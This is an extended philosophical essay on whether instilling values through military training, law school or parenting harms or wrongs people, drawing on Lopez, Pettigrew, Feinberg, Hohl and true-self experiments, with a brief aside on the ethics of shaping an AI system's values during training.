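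However, to consent is to give permission, and people can do that without being able to predict how they will feel about the result. We don't think a marriage is invalid because neither partner knew what being married would be like. A recruit can't know what it is like to care more about his unit than about himself, but he can know that this is the aim, how the instructors will pursue it, how long the change usually lasts, and how many graduates regret it. If he goes ahead, he knowingly takes a risk with his own life, which he normally has a right to do.

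Paul suggests that people can make these choices rationally by asking whether they want to discover what the new life, and their new preferences, would be like. Some recruits may well want that. But in wanting it they don't authorize an instructor to choose any values he likes, so they also need to know which values the training instils.

The problem is less serious when the change is narrow. The man who learns to love opera for his wife's sake will still care about his marriage, so he can check later whether the change has done what he wanted. If the enthusiast has only come to enjoy what he already believed to be good, he too can judge the result by a standard he held before. A recruit whose loyalty to his unit comes to outrank his family, his comfort and his own judgement has fewer of his old standards left for judging the change.

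Unlike a patient under anaesthetic, a recruit is awake, and his instructors can ask him every week whether he wants to continue. But his answers become harder to interpret. If he says in the second week that he wants to leave, he may just be tired and homesick. If he says in the eighth week that he wants to stay, his training may be partly responsible. A fortnight at home halfway through, with the option of not coming back, would make his decision to continue much more convincing.

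Lopez warns against always siding with the earlier self. A frightened person's friends may guilt her into riding a roller coaster, and when it stops she says, "Let's do it again!" Nobody thinks we must respect her earlier fear and keep her off. That is reasonable, but whether she should ride again is a different question from whether her friends should have pushed her. The ride is also short and leaves most of her standards unchanged.

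### Whether consent is only a sign of fit

Lopez compares the helpful indoctrinator to a surgeon, who cuts into people at their direction to give them something they want. Nobody would call it immoral for patients to operate on themselves if they could do so safely, so it isn't immoral for the surgeon to do it for them.

Lopez suspects that consent is "something of a red herring" in this comparison. Surgeons operate on unconscious patients in emergencies without asking, because they presume that the patients would want it. He infers that consent is mainly a sign that a treatment, or a new value, fits what the person already cares about. If he is right, an indoctrinator who knew someone's values perfectly would gain nothing by asking for consent.

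The emergency case doesn't support a claim that strong. Suppose a patient is awake and refuses an operation that fits her values very well. Perhaps she wants to keep playing tennis, and the operation is her only chance. The surgeon may try to persuade her but may not sedate her and operate. We rely on presumed wishes in emergencies because we can't ask the patient, but instructors can nearly always ask recruits and law students.

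Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher of law, defends another limit on what we may do for people without their consent. In an article on wrongful life (1999), she argues that a rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to save him from something worse. But nobody may injure him without his consent just to give him a benefit such as an exceptional memory, even if the memory would help him more than the injury harmed him. Boot camp involves exhaustion and intimidation, and for most recruits its values are at best a benefit, not a rescue. So even if the training would suit a young man perfectly, the rescue case does not justify putting him through it without asking him.

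Lopez's claim is more plausible if we restrict it to whether indoctrination does people good. He says elsewhere that consent is relevant to whether someone's autonomy suffers, and denies only that it settles whether the indoctrination itself harms them. A boy who enlists to impress his friends may consent fully and end up with values that suit him badly. He then has little ground for saying that the army usurped his authority, but the training may still have been bad for him. Consent and fit therefore need separate evidence, because neither establishes the other.

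### Whether the violation is a harm

Lopez counts an affront to autonomy as a harm, but Arthur Ripstein's example of a stranger who naps in your home suggests that it could instead be a wrong that does no harm. Ripstein, a legal philosopher, argues in *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006) that each of us is entitled to decide what our own body and property are used for. The stranger wrongs you by using your home for a purpose you didn't choose, whether or not this leaves you worse off.

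Lopez also imagines a housebreaker, one who does the dishes and takes out the trash. If we had a guarantee that he would do nothing else, Lopez says, we wouldn't mind and would probably be grateful. He thinks such a break-in upsets us because of what might have happened, which makes our objection a matter of prudence. But if people learned that a man had let himself in every Tuesday for ten years and washed the dishes well, some wouldn't mind, while others would still be furious even though all the risk was in the past. Ripstein can explain why their anger is not silly, since it was up to them to decide who came into their kitchen.

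If Ripstein is right about houses, the same may be true of values, which are surely more personal. The dean who had Beth brainwashed used her whole working life for his own purposes. But while it is usually clear when someone has entered a house without permission, friends, novelists and employers affect what we care about all the time without asking. We could hardly live together if each of these influences were a trespass, so an account of trespass on values needs some way to tell which influences are wrongs. Garnett's idea of a foreign will might supply one, although Garnett doesn't offer it for that purpose.

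Garnett treats autonomy as an ingredient of a flourishing life. On this account, people who are excessively subject to other people's wills, such as slaves and cult members, are badly off, but this doesn't directly imply that anyone has violated their rights. So a contented graduate could have been harmed. But Garnett thinks it mainly matters that people have enough autonomy, and that other goods, such as friendship and community, can compete with it. A soldier whose instructors instilled one value, and who otherwise runs his own life, probably has enough autonomy.

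Shiffrin's account of harm gives a different result. She thinks harms typically cut people off from their own will by imposing conditions that they would not choose and can't control. Pain and paralysis are clear examples. So is Alice's craving for heroin, which persists against her considered judgement even though she brought it on herself. The former recruit who wishes he could stop treating written orders as final is in a similar but milder condition.

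But Shiffrin's account has the awkward implication that the more thorough value training is, the less harm it seems to do. If a soldier wholeheartedly endorses the loyalty he was trained to have, his will doesn't conflict with his life, so on this account he isn't harmed. Replying that his will isn't his own because somebody else formed it would assume what Frankfurt disputes. It seems better to say that the training may have harmed him while he was still resisting it, and that if he never agreed to it, it wronged him, and his later contentment doesn't change that.

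Whether a soldier has been harmed or only wronged also affects what his trainers should do about it. Someone who can't get rid of a value he disowns needs help doing so. A sergeant who is thriving, but whose recruiter lied to him about what the training would do, may not want that help. He can still ask the army to admit the lie, let him leave if he now wants to, and tell the next recruit the truth.

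## Comparing the new values with the person's earlier ones

Tom grew up on a farm in a family of pacifists. He liked working alone and never wanted to give or take orders. The army conscripted him at eighteen, and ten years later he is a contented sergeant who puts his unit first and can't imagine going back. Suppose that his loyalty is defensible, that he reasons as well as ever, and that we have already decided whether the army had any right to train him. At eighteen he would have been appalled by the life he now leads, but today he is glad of it. Which reaction should we use to decide whether the training left him worse off?

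Lopez calls this difficulty the Authentic Subject Problem. After successful training, a person sincerely holds his new values, so we can't say that they aren't his or that he wishes he had kept the old ones. Nor can we simply side with the earlier self, as Lopez's roller coaster example showed. The problem gets worse the better the training works. Deep and lasting indoctrination seems more harmful than a half-successful attempt, so if the harm is a loss of authenticity, the deeply indoctrinated person must be the less authentic of the two, even though he holds his values more sincerely.

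### Two standards and two verdicts

The usual test of harm compares Tom's life with the life he would have had without the training. Suppose we score both lives out of ten, first by the values he had at eighteen and then by the values he has now.

| | By his earlier values | By his later values |
|---|---|---|
| Life on the farm | 7 | 3 |
| Life in the army | 4 | 8 |

The training left him three points worse off by his earlier values and five points better off by his later ones. We can't conclude that he came out two points ahead, because a point on one scale may not be worth a point on the other. For example, soldiers may just give higher scores. Until we choose a standard, or a way of combining the two, we can't use the test to say whether the training harmed him.

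Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, discusses how the same difficulty arises for people making decisions. In one of his examples, Aneri has to choose between training for the police and working as a conservation officer. She values conformity a little more than self-direction. Given her present values, conservation work would suit her well and police work would frustrate her. But she expects police training to make her value conformity more. Police work would then suit her new values very slightly better than conservation work suits her present ones.

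If we judge each life by the values of the person living it, Aneri should join the police, and Tom is better off in the army by 8 to 7. But the same rule would favour training a prisoner to love his cell, if he came to love it enough.

Later regret is no more reliable than later gladness as a sign of whether new values have harmed someone. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, is thinking of writing a novel that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards, so she would end up wishing she hadn't written it. It would be odd to conclude from her regret alone that becoming a better judge of novels had harmed her.

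A similar problem arises with nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. One test of whether a nudge is legitimate is whether the person nudged thinks it is. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein objected in 2019 that this test often seems to fail when a nudge changes someone's values, because the person may approve only because of the change. Pettigrew takes the objection seriously enough to look for a different test.

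### Weighing the earlier values against the later ones

Pettigrew rejects three ways of avoiding the choice between standards. The first is to deny that a person's basic values change. Tom, for instance, might always have wanted a life that suited him, and the training might have changed only which life did. The second is to ask how much a person values having each set of values. The third is to measure every life by the one correct set of values. This would be especially hard to apply to Tom, because independence and comradeship are both optional values.

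Pettigrew himself proposes taking a weighted average of the values a person has at different times. When he was deciding whether to adopt a child, he thought of himself as a collective of different selves whose values all had to count. Much of his book is about how to set the weights.

We can try this on Tom if we assume the two scales are comparable. Let *w* be the weight of his earlier values and 1 − *w* the weight of his later ones.

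- The farm scores 7*w* + 3(1 − *w*), or 3 + 4*w*.
- The army scores 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*), or 8 − 4*w*.

The scores are equal when *w* is 0.625, so the training harmed Tom if and only if his earlier values deserve more than 62.5 per cent of the weight. With equal weights, the army scores higher, by 6 to 5.

But if Tom had stayed on the farm, he would never have had a soldier's values, so it isn't clear why they should count when we assess that life. Suppose we count only the values he would have held in each life. The farm then scores 7. The army still scores 6 with equal weights, because he would have held both sets of values at different times. The verdict now favors the farm instead of the army, even though the scores and the equal weights haven't changed.

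Pettigrew mainly asks how someone should choose for himself, and it seems reasonable to let people decide how much weight to give their own future values. But a judge would be setting the weights for someone else, after the event. She can use the arithmetic to see what her verdict depends on, but she would need a further argument to justify any particular weights.

### Harm as departure from earlier values

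Lopez asks how far the new values depart from the old ones, rather than trying to score the two lives. He calls training *deviant indoctrination* if it instils values at odds with those the person already had, even if the new values are excellent. Lopez thinks that such training harms people by making their lives less meaningful, and that a greater departure does more harm. He draws on three philosophers to explain why.

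He takes from Susan Wolf the idea that a meaningful life is different from a happy or a moral one. Wolf thinks that meaning comes from "loving objects worthy of love and engaging with them in a positive way." A person must therefore find her projects fulfilling, and the projects must also have some value that doesn't depend on her fulfillment. Wolf doubts that someone whose world revolves around a pet goldfish meets the second condition, however much she loves the fish.

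Wolf leaves open what makes a project valuable in this second way. Lopez suggests that other people do. Solving crosswords alone all day may seem empty, but he imagines a country that sends its best solver abroad to compete for national honour and welcomes him home with a parade. But admiration isn't enough if people admire the wrong thing. Lopez imagines a basketball star who cares about playing in his own style while his fans care only about winning. They don't value *his* project, so he may despair despite their cheers.

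Lopez takes from Charles Taylor's *The Ethics of Authenticity* (1991) the idea that people work out their identities in conversation with others, not alone. They do this against a background of what Taylor calls "horizons of significance", such as the needs of other people, family duties or religious commitments. Someone who decided to build his identity around having a certain number of hairs on his head would not have a significant identity unless some religious or other story made that number significant. For Taylor, an authentic identity needs contributions from both the person and these horizons. Lopez argues that deviant indoctrination silences the person's side of the conversation.

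In an example from John Martin Fischer, a sculptor makes a statue, but if he hadn't, someone else would have made one exactly like it. The sculptor therefore makes no difference to what statue the world contains. Fischer thinks the sculptor's work still has value because he expresses himself in it, or, as Fischer puts it, makes a statement. We would have learned nothing about him from the other artist's statue. Lopez thinks two people can likewise have identical values even though only one person's values express who that person was.

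Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A life is more worth living if it is more meaningful.
2. A person's projects make his life meaningful when he loves them and other people value in them what he does.
3. For this to happen, the projects must express who he is.
4. If a trainer has given him values opposed to his earlier ones, projects based on the new values express the trainer's will instead of his own.
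5. Such projects therefore add less meaning to his life, and the training has harmed him to that extent.

### The willing recruit and the reluctant pacifist

Suppose that Helen, who has wanted to be a soldier since she was eight, goes through basic training with Tom and comes out with the same values. Lopez similarly contrasts an aspiring recruit with a reluctant pacifist. Helen's loyalty to her unit grows out of what she already cared about, as a man's new love of opera may grow out of love for his wife. Her earlier values largely explain how she became a soldier, while the army's training explains nearly all of Tom's change.

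Most of us would probably agree that Tom has more to complain about than Helen, but we can explain this without Lopez's theory of meaning. Helen's life in the army is better than her civilian life would have been, whether we judge by her earlier values or her later ones, so we don't need to choose between them. The usual test is inconclusive for Tom, so Lopez needs his theory to justify his further claim that the training harmed Tom.

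The harm comes in degrees. Lopez thinks that if someone indoctrinated him to love strawberry ice cream, which he doesn't much like, his life would become only slightly less meaningful. He contrasts this with becoming a zealous worshipper of Gozer, the demon in the film *Ghostbusters*, when his friends might say that he wasn't Mike any more. The new devotion might contradict what he used to believe, or it might take up so much time and energy that he became a husband "a distant second". A judge should look for both effects. Tom's loyalty to his unit contradicts his pacifism but not his love for his sister, though he may not have written to her for two years.

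A new value can also fit some of a person's earlier values but conflict with her wish to develop it herself. Lopez imagines a painter struggling with a portrait when a friend walks in and, without asking, smears red paint across it. If this is exactly what the picture needed, the painter may be delighted. But he may be furious if he wanted to solve the problem himself, even though the picture now looks just as he hoped. Similarly, Helen might have wanted to become disciplined through her own efforts, and might feel that her instructors took that chance from her.

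Lopez offers no unit for measuring departure, and it isn't obvious what baseline to use. If Tom would have given up pacifism even if he had stayed on the farm, then comparing him with his eighteen-year-old self exaggerates how much the army changed him. It would be fairer to compare Tom as a sergeant with the farmer he would have been at twenty-eight, but it is much harder to know what that farmer would have cared about.

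### Whether the soldier's projects lose their meaning

Step 4 is the least secure part of Lopez's argument. Tom spends his weekends teaching new recruits to read maps. He loves doing it, the recruits are grateful, and they value it for the same reason he does, that it keeps people from getting lost. This seems to be the sort of shared project that Lopez thinks makes a life meaningful. To deny that it makes Tom's life meaningful, Lopez has to say that Tom isn't really "there" to be appreciated.

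Fischer's sculptor example gives this claim only limited support. The sculptor has no part in making the other artist's statue, but Tom makes his own decisions every day. Tom is more like a sculptor whose teacher changed his taste against his wishes and who has made statues by the new standard ever since. We might say the teacher wronged him and still think the statues express him. Lopez concedes that the analogy breaks down because people can't be separated from their identities as an artist can from a statue. He also admits that it seems possible to acquire a love of opera inauthentically and then pursue it authentically, though he then argues against this.

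It is also unclear who is harmed. Lopez says that in the most extreme cases, the new person in your body might have a meaningful life but wouldn't be you in any meaningful sense. If so, the training resembles a death, and the contented graduate isn't its victim. In milder cases, Lopez treats the graduate as the same person with a less meaningful life. We have to decide which description fits Tom before we can say what the harm is. The milder one seems right, because he remembers the farm, keeps in touch with his old friends and still likes to be alone on Sundays. But if he is the same person, it is harder to deny that the map lessons are his own.

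Lopez is more persuasive about how the parts of Tom's life fit together. At eighteen he had hopes he cared about and had begun to build on, and the army cut them off for its own reasons. We might think this was bad for him even if what replaced them is meaningful too. That loss would be a harm, but it wouldn't show that Tom's present life is emptier than Helen's.

### The cruel man who becomes kind

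Lopez mentions turning Mother Teresa into a serial killer "or vice versa", and agrees that one of these changes would obviously be preferable. But both changes are enormous if we measure only how far the new values depart from the earlier ones. Suppose Victor enjoys frightening people and belongs to a gang that admires him for it. Somebody trains him, against every value he has, to care about others. He leaves the gang and spends his evenings visiting sick children. On Lopez's account, this training harmed Victor at least as much as the army harmed Tom.

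Lopez can soften this conclusion by saying that the training harmed Victor in one respect, as a surgeon harms a patient by removing a gangrenous leg. The training may have benefited him overall, since he now has better friends and is less likely to go to prison. It may also have been permissible because of the people it protected, and Lopez allows that the content of a value can make such a difference. These replies are reasonable, but they don't remove the implication that Victor's visits add little meaning to his life, which is odd because the children are glad to see him and he is glad that they are.

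Wolf could say that Victor lost very little, because frightening people was never worthy of love. Lopez can't easily give this reply, because on Lopez's view a project can gain value when other people value it, and the gang valued Victor's cruelty for the same reasons he did. Wolf had objected to this sort of view on the grounds that if one person can be mistaken about value, so can five thousand. Lopez answers that a whole society can be wrong about morality without being wrong about what is meaningful. If so, Victor's life in the gang may have been meaningful as well as vicious, in which case the training deprived him of that meaning.

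Another reply draws on Charles Taylor's idea of authenticity. If an authentic identity has to take account of the needs of others, Victor's earlier identity was already defective, since he treated those needs as a source of amusement. The training overrode his own view of who he should be, but it also led him to take other people's needs seriously for the first time. However, anyone who gives this reply is judging harm not only by how far the new values are from the old ones, but also by whether the person has moved towards or away from something worth caring about.

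That may be the right conclusion about required values. If everyone has decisive reason to care about other people's pain, then Victor had that reason while he was still in the gang, and the training brought his feelings into line with it. Tom, however, had no decisive reason to become a soldier. The distance between old and new values therefore seems a better guide to harm when the new values are optional.

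### Experiments on the true self

Many people would instead say that Victor had been kind underneath all along, just as readers of *A Christmas Carol* tend to think that Scrooge finds his true nature when he becomes generous. If this is correct, Victor's new values were never really a departure from his earlier ones, and Lopez could avoid saying that the training harmed him.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested when people talk this way. In their first study, participants read about people who differed from them in almost every way and whose behaviour had changed for the better, for the worse, or in a morally neutral way. Participants then said whether the new behaviour reflected the person's true self or only a surface self. They were more likely to choose the true self when the change was for the better.

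Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated this study and the one that followed it with 803 Americans recruited online. After allowing for other factors in the analysis, the type of change accounted for about 39 per cent of the variation in participants' choices in the original first study and about 20 per cent in the replication, a smaller but still substantial effect. The researchers report in their *Reply to decision letter #372* that, on a separate rating scale, good changes averaged 68.4 as signs of the true self and bad changes 54.9. Neutral changes scored lowest, so participants didn't regard bad changes as irrelevant to who someone is.

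The second study matters more for anyone judging a soldier. Newman and colleagues described some changes towards liberal values and others towards conservative ones. Liberals were more likely to see the true self in the liberal changes, and conservatives in the conservative ones. The effect was small, explaining about 4 per cent of the variation, and the data were compatible with almost no effect. When Lee and Feldman repeated the study, the effect explained about 35 per cent. They had changed the rating scale and let participants describe themselves as independent, so we shouldn't conclude much from the difference in size, but the replication makes it much harder to dismiss the original result as chance.

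They also found that people were slightly more likely to attribute a change to the true self if they thought it fitted social norms (the correlations were mostly between about 0.1 and 0.3). So Tom's neighbours in a garrison town might be more likely than his neighbours at home to say that the army had brought out the real Tom.

In these experiments, liberals and conservatives drew different conclusions from the same stories, which suggests that they relied on their own values as well as on what they had learned about the person. The results could still be taken to show that the content of a value matters. Perhaps people are right that everyone is good underneath, or perhaps "true self" is our name for the part of a person worth encouraging. But if calling a change authentic is partly a way of approving of it, we can't use its authenticity as independent evidence that it did no harm, because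 we would first have to show that the new value was good.

The other possibility is that the experiments record only a bias. That wouldn't refute Lopez, whose measure is supposed to depend on what a person cared about, not on what observers admire. But it would weaken some of his evidence, because he relies on our horror at certain transformations and on friends who say that a convert isn't the man they knew. People may say this more readily when they dislike the change. A contribution to *'True self' Journal Club*, an online discussion of this research, describes the psychologist Nina Strohminger's finding that relatives of people with dementia reported a sharper loss of the true self when the disease affected moral judgement than when it mainly affected memory and language. The relatives could have been noticing something real about identity, or grieving because someone they loved had become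 unkind.

The experiments can't settle which interpretation is correct, because participants only reported what they thought about the true self. A judge can still guard against the bias. If she wants to say that Tom found his true self in the army, she can imagine a sergeant's son who is just as devoted to soldiering at eighteen, until a pacifist commune trains him just as thoroughly to love farming. If she would say that he lost himself, she should ask whether she judges the two cases differently only because she prefers soldiers.

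The judge should also ask Tom's family and comrades about what he did and said, rather than who he really was. His sister may say that the army took her brother away, and his corporal that it made a man of him, but neither is a neutral witness. His sister can probably remember what he did when his father asked him to shoot a fox, or whether he ever talked about leaving the farm, and the judge can learn more from that about what the army changed.

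## Telling indoctrination from ordinary value formation

Tom didn't choose to be a pacifist or a soldier. He grew up among pacifists and had strong feelings about war before he was old enough to think about it. If he complains that the army gave him values without asking, a general could answer that his parents did the same. Everyone's first values come from causes they had no say in, so the objection applies equally to every childhood, and we can't use it to show what is wrong with boot camp in particular.

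### Reason and habit

A two-year-old can't weigh the reasons for telling the truth, so her parents have to get her into the habit before she understands the point of it. But they hope she will one day be honest because she sees the point. Peters (1974), in *Reason and Habit*, called this the paradox of moral education, the puzzle of how anyone reaches "the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition." Harðarson (2021), in *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke's Second Perfection*, points out that the paradox is a difficulty rather than a logical contradiction. It arises for anyone who agrees with Aristotle that other people have to train us to follow reason, because Aristotle didn't explain in detail how such training leads to autonomy.

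Whether someone acquired a value through habit matters less than whether the habit helps them notice reasons. In *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, Vigani argues that the paradox, an apparent conflict between habit and thought, comes from misunderstanding Aristotle, and that forming habits is part of how good people learn to see the world correctly. Suppose a boy's mother makes him ask his grandmother every Sunday how she is. At first he recites the question and runs off. After a year he notices that she winces on the stairs, and he carries her shopping up without being told. The habit put him in a position to notice a reason to help. Other habits turn people away from reasons, as when pupils learn to change the subject whenever they feel a doubt.

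Hare thought early training isn't indoctrination if the adults want the child to think for herself later. Lang (2007), in *The Great Indoctrination Re-construction Project*, reports that Hare rejected content as the test because it would require a right doctrine that the teacher knew. Hare didn't accept method as the test either, but he thought a teacher's methods are a clue to her intentions. Thomas Green allowed adults to teach small children without giving reasons, for instance about hot stoves, but only so that reasons could later justify what the children believed.

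The values a child uses to decide what counts as a reason are harder to redeem than a belief about stoves, which she can test when she is older by holding her hand near one. Lopez quotes Siegel's admission that a child has to learn what a reason is before anybody can give her reasons. He also cites C. J. B. MacMillan, who took from Wittgenstein the idea that each of us inherits a picture of the world that we can't justify by anything more basic. James Garrison suggested that teachers could later encourage pupils to doubt this picture and offer them a second one, so that they can choose rationally between the two. But a pupil needs some standard for choosing, which she probably got from her upbringing. Lopez concludes that education needs indoctrination, even if teachers encourage criticism afterwards.

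On his broad definition of indoctrination, he is probably right. But people can criticize one of their values without stepping outside all of them at once. A girl whose parents taught her honesty and kindness finds that the two conflict when her aunt knits her a jumper she dislikes and asks whether she likes it. She can use either value to question the other, and over the years she may revise both a good deal. Hare's later stage can therefore make a real difference even though nobody reaches it without values.

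### When good reasons support the lesson

Hare excuses early training because of the adults' aims. In a 1982 article, George Sher and William Bennett defended it by pointing to the reasons that support the lesson. They were defending directive moral education, in which adults deliberately instil good habits through methods such as example, praise and punishment. Few families could manage without such methods. Merry notes that even asking a child how she would like it if someone treated her that way appeals to sentiment more than it offers an argument, and is often hard to distinguish from guilt or social pressure.

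Sher and Bennett answer the objection that someone who is honest out of trained habit isn't acting autonomously by arguing that autonomous people act on good reasons. A small child can't do this yet, so training doesn't take the ability away from her, and it may help her to use it later. Suppose that at fifteen she finds a purse on a bus. She understands why she should hand it in, but she also wants the money. If years of praise and scolding have weakened that temptation, she is more likely to act on the reasons she sees. Training her to steal would have the opposite effect, because there are no good reasons for stealing that she could come to appreciate.

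This defence assumes that she comes to appreciate the reasons for honesty. If her parents never help her to, she may hand in the purse at fifteen because she expects a scolding if she keeps it, just as she would have at five. A person can hold a value without knowing the good reasons for it.

Sher and Bennett were writing about children, and much of their argument doesn't extend to adults. A nineteen-year-old recruit can understand why soldiers should obey orders under fire. His instructors could give him the reasons and let him decide, and if they rely on punishment instead, they bypass an ability he already has. But adults don't always act on reasons they accept. If a recruit agrees that he should stay at his post but knows that he would probably run, drill can help him do what he thinks is right, just as early training helps the girl on the bus.

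The law student's wish to hand over the photograph is a scruple, not a temptation like the girl's wish for the money. It is one of the reasons she has to weigh, and it may be the one she ought to act on. Her professors may believe that mocking her for it weakens an impulse that would get in the way of her duty, but they would have to show that the scruple is mistaken before they could claim that weakening it helps her act on good reasons.

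Many optional values also have good reasons behind them. One man can have good reasons to live for his unit, and another equally good reasons to live for his orchard. Sher and Bennett's condition would be met whichever way someone trained Tom, so it can't explain why he has a complaint about being pushed towards a life he would have hated at the time. Their argument is most convincing for basic moral standards like those Hand defends, where the alternative is lying or stealing rather than another good life.

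### Keeping a child's future open

The philosopher Joel Feinberg placed stricter limits on parents. In a 1980 essay, he argued that children have some rights that adults hold in trust until the children are old enough to use them. A baby can't walk down the pavement, but someone who cuts off her legs violates her right to do so later. Feinberg thought a narrow upbringing can similarly violate a child's rights by closing off lives she might have chosen as an adult.

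Feinberg's main example was *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. The court accepted that further schooling would endanger the way of life of the Amish, a Christian community who live apart from modern industrial society. Feinberg seems to have agreed with the decision on practical legal grounds, but he complained that such an education makes it practically impossible for a child to become an engineer, a doctor or a lawyer. He wanted education to be as neutral as possible between different ways of life.

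In 2003, Claudia Mills replied that this neutrality is so far out of reach that parents shouldn't even try to approximate it. In a passage Lopez quotes, she discusses a little boy who surveys various creeds and rituals week by week. He learns something about each religion but never experiences belonging to one. By trying to keep all of these futures open, his parents have partly closed them off. Mills also points out that nobody can learn every instrument well. She thinks music lessons are valuable because they make a child's life richer now, not because they preserve her options.

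Lopez thinks that parents could at least approach neutrality, since futures can be more or less open, but he objects that an open future is worth nothing until somebody lives it. If he had died at eighteen, he says, the world would not have lost a chief executive, a poet, a spy and a Supreme Court judge, because he could never have been all of them. He thinks a child needs the chance to use her abilities, and that any reasonably rich culture will provide that chance. Someone who would have become an engineer in modern America might become a blacksmith among the Amish, and someone inclined to be a lawyer might become a preacher. A farmer's child in 3000 BC could not become a computer programmer, but he could find other uses for the same talents.

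This is a good reason not to measure harm by counting the careers that an upbringing rules out, since every upbringing rules out most of them. But the substitutes Lopez suggests aren't available to everyone. The Amish ordain only men, so a girl with a gift for argument can't become a preacher. And an Amish child who leaves has to earn a living among people who finished high school, whereas the farmer's child in 3000 BC could not have moved to a city where people worked as programmers.

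Another of Lopez's examples suggests that being able to leave a community can be important. He cites a newspaper report about Vernon Yoder, whose family gave up their Amish settlement in Washington State and returned to Wisconsin because there were too few Amish people for his children to marry. The Yoders had another community to go to, but a child whose education suits her for only one community is in trouble if that community dwindles and there is no other like it.

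Feinberg's argument applies less directly to adults, because nobody holds their rights in trust. If a twenty-year-old recruit knowingly chooses a way of life that rules out others, he is exercising the right that his parents were supposed to protect. A judge can still ask what he could do if he left the army, since a soldier who has learned a civilian trade has a better chance of acting on second thoughts.

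### Whether there is an earlier self

Feinberg noticed a problem with his view that parents should respect a child's inclinations, which is that parents also help to create them. He answered that even a young child has a rudimentary character, such as being sociable or private, and that her character at each stage helps to shape it at the next. Lopez accepts that children have such tendencies but thinks they are too vague to point towards any particular way of life. He also suggests that very young children want to belong to the group around them. If so, parents who pass on their group's values are not working against anything the child cares about, whereas the army worked against much of what Tom cared about.

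This makes departure from earlier values a poor test of indoctrination in very young children. Suppose a sect raises a girl from birth to worship its leader as the Messiah. Her devotion doesn't conflict with her earlier values because she had hardly any. Lopez can object that the leader isn't the Messiah, but he can't easily say that the sect has separated her from a former self. Yet she doesn't seem any better off than an adult recruit who has lost one.

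A similar question arises about artificial minds. One possible defence of choosing an AI system's values is that this can't wrong the system, because it has no earlier self to override. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, discuss this defence in the case of Emma, an imagined computer emulation of a human brain. Her makers can't simply give her the values they want when they create her, so they cultivate them over a long period of training and erase thoughts and goals they don't like. By the later stages she has goals of her own for them to override. At the beginning, however, her thinking is so incoherent that it would be a stretch to say she has beliefs or desires, and in that respect she is more like a newborn than like Tom. They extend their argument to near-term successors of current AI systems, but only those with a non-negligible chance of having moral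 interests.

### Parents who think they are right

Matthew Clayton, a political philosopher, thinks it is wrong for parents to pass on a contested view of how to live, such as a religion or veganism, on the grounds that they believe it is correct. Hohl (2025), in *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children*, explains that Clayton objects mainly to the parents' motives. Two children may be served the same meat. On his view, parents who serve it only to give their child a balanced diet respect her independence, but parents who serve it to turn her into a meat-eater don't. Similarly, parents may choose a religious school because it is nearby, but not to make their child religious.

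Clayton compares children to patients in a coma. A surgeon shouldn't give a comatose patient a nose job, because he can wait until she wakes up and ask her. Parents should likewise wait until a child can judge religions for herself. Otherwise she may grow up to object that they decided without her consent.

Adam Swift reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He thinks parents may pass on their religious views only as far as a flourishing relationship with their child requires. An atheist mother may tell her son what she believes if she would otherwise feel that he didn't understand her, and he could well become an atheist as a result. But she must not try to make him one just because she thinks atheism is true.

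Hohl agrees that parents should respect children's independence but rejects the comparison with a coma. Children are forming values throughout their childhood, and they take part in the process by arguing and asking questions. A child of four or five may already be asking about the nature of God. Hohl therefore distinguishes between influencing a child's values and trying to control them. Parents may argue for their own view of life if they meet several conditions:

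- They encourage the child to ask questions and reflect.
- They tell the truth about their own view and others.
- They don't punish her for disagreeing.
- They don't make her pretend to agree.
- They show respect for values that differ from their own.

Hohl also requires parents to let their children spend time with other adults who hold different views, because parents have so much power over young children that even gentle persuasion may be hard to resist. For example, an atheist father should let a Christian friend argue for Christianity in front of his daughter, though the father may argue back.

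These conditions are fairly strict. According to Hohl, they rule out sending a child to a religious school to make her adopt its faith, or getting her to pray before dinner so that she becomes a believer without thinking about it. The conditions are also easier for an outsider to apply than Clayton's test, because we can often find out whether parents punished their daughter for disagreeing, but not what they hoped for when they served beef. For Hohl, however, the difference between influence and control lies in the parents' intentions. A charming father who meets all the conditions may end up with more power over his daughter's values than an inept, domineering one.

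Boot camp would fail most of these conditions. Instructors punish disobedience, require outward loyalty and keep other influences away. But recruits are adults, who can agree to treatment that nobody may impose on a child. Law professors allow their students to disagree, though a student who expects the class to laugh at her may keep quiet.

Clayton and Hohl restrict only the teaching of contested views. Hohl finds it plausible that all children must learn some core views about justice and morality, so parents may insist that their children don't hit people. We therefore have to decide which values are contested before we can apply either account.

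John Tillson, one of Hand's critics, argues that children have claims on the people who influence them, based on children's interests in their well-being, in becoming autonomous, and in receiving equal concern and respect. Indoctrination can harm a child by making her worse at reasoning, and wrong her by denying her the chance to form judgements in response to evidence. But Tillson thinks adults also have duties to help children learn important information and skills. A parent who avoided every risk of influencing a child could fail in those duties.

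### What an indoctrinator adds

People's values also change without a teacher, as when a man stops caring about promotion after a heart attack. Lopez imagines himself as a gentle knitter of tea cosies whose plane crashes in the jungle. After five years of fighting wild animals to survive, he walks out convinced that the good life is one of battle and blood. Suppose instead that an indoctrinator had arranged the experience and produced the same values. Even philosophers who think that a value's history matters have to explain why it matters that a person caused the change.

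According to Lopez, Gideon Yaffe answers that an indoctrinator would react if the victim tried to escape. If the knitter begins to miss his tea cosies, an indoctrinator will try to stop him from changing back, but nothing in the jungle will. The indoctrinator's victim is therefore less free, even if he never tries to change. This describes a cult whose members watch one another well, but it is less helpful for judging the former recruit who manages a warehouse, because his instructors lost interest in him long ago.

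Some ordinary communities also react in this way. Merry describes people who grow up in small villages where the neighbours notice unusual beliefs and frown on them. The neighbours may never have tried to instil anything, but they can make it hard for someone to change her mind. If indoctrination limits freedom because other people would resist a change, some ordinary upbringings may limit it more than law school does.

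Lopez gives a different answer. In the jungle, he says, the only values involved are those he brought with him. He already valued both gentleness and survival, and he learned which mattered more to him when he had to choose. An indoctrinator has values of his own and subordinates the victim's values to them. Lopez compares the two cases to tripping over a stone and being pushed by someone. An indoctrinator who changes people against their earlier values makes their identities serve his own purposes.

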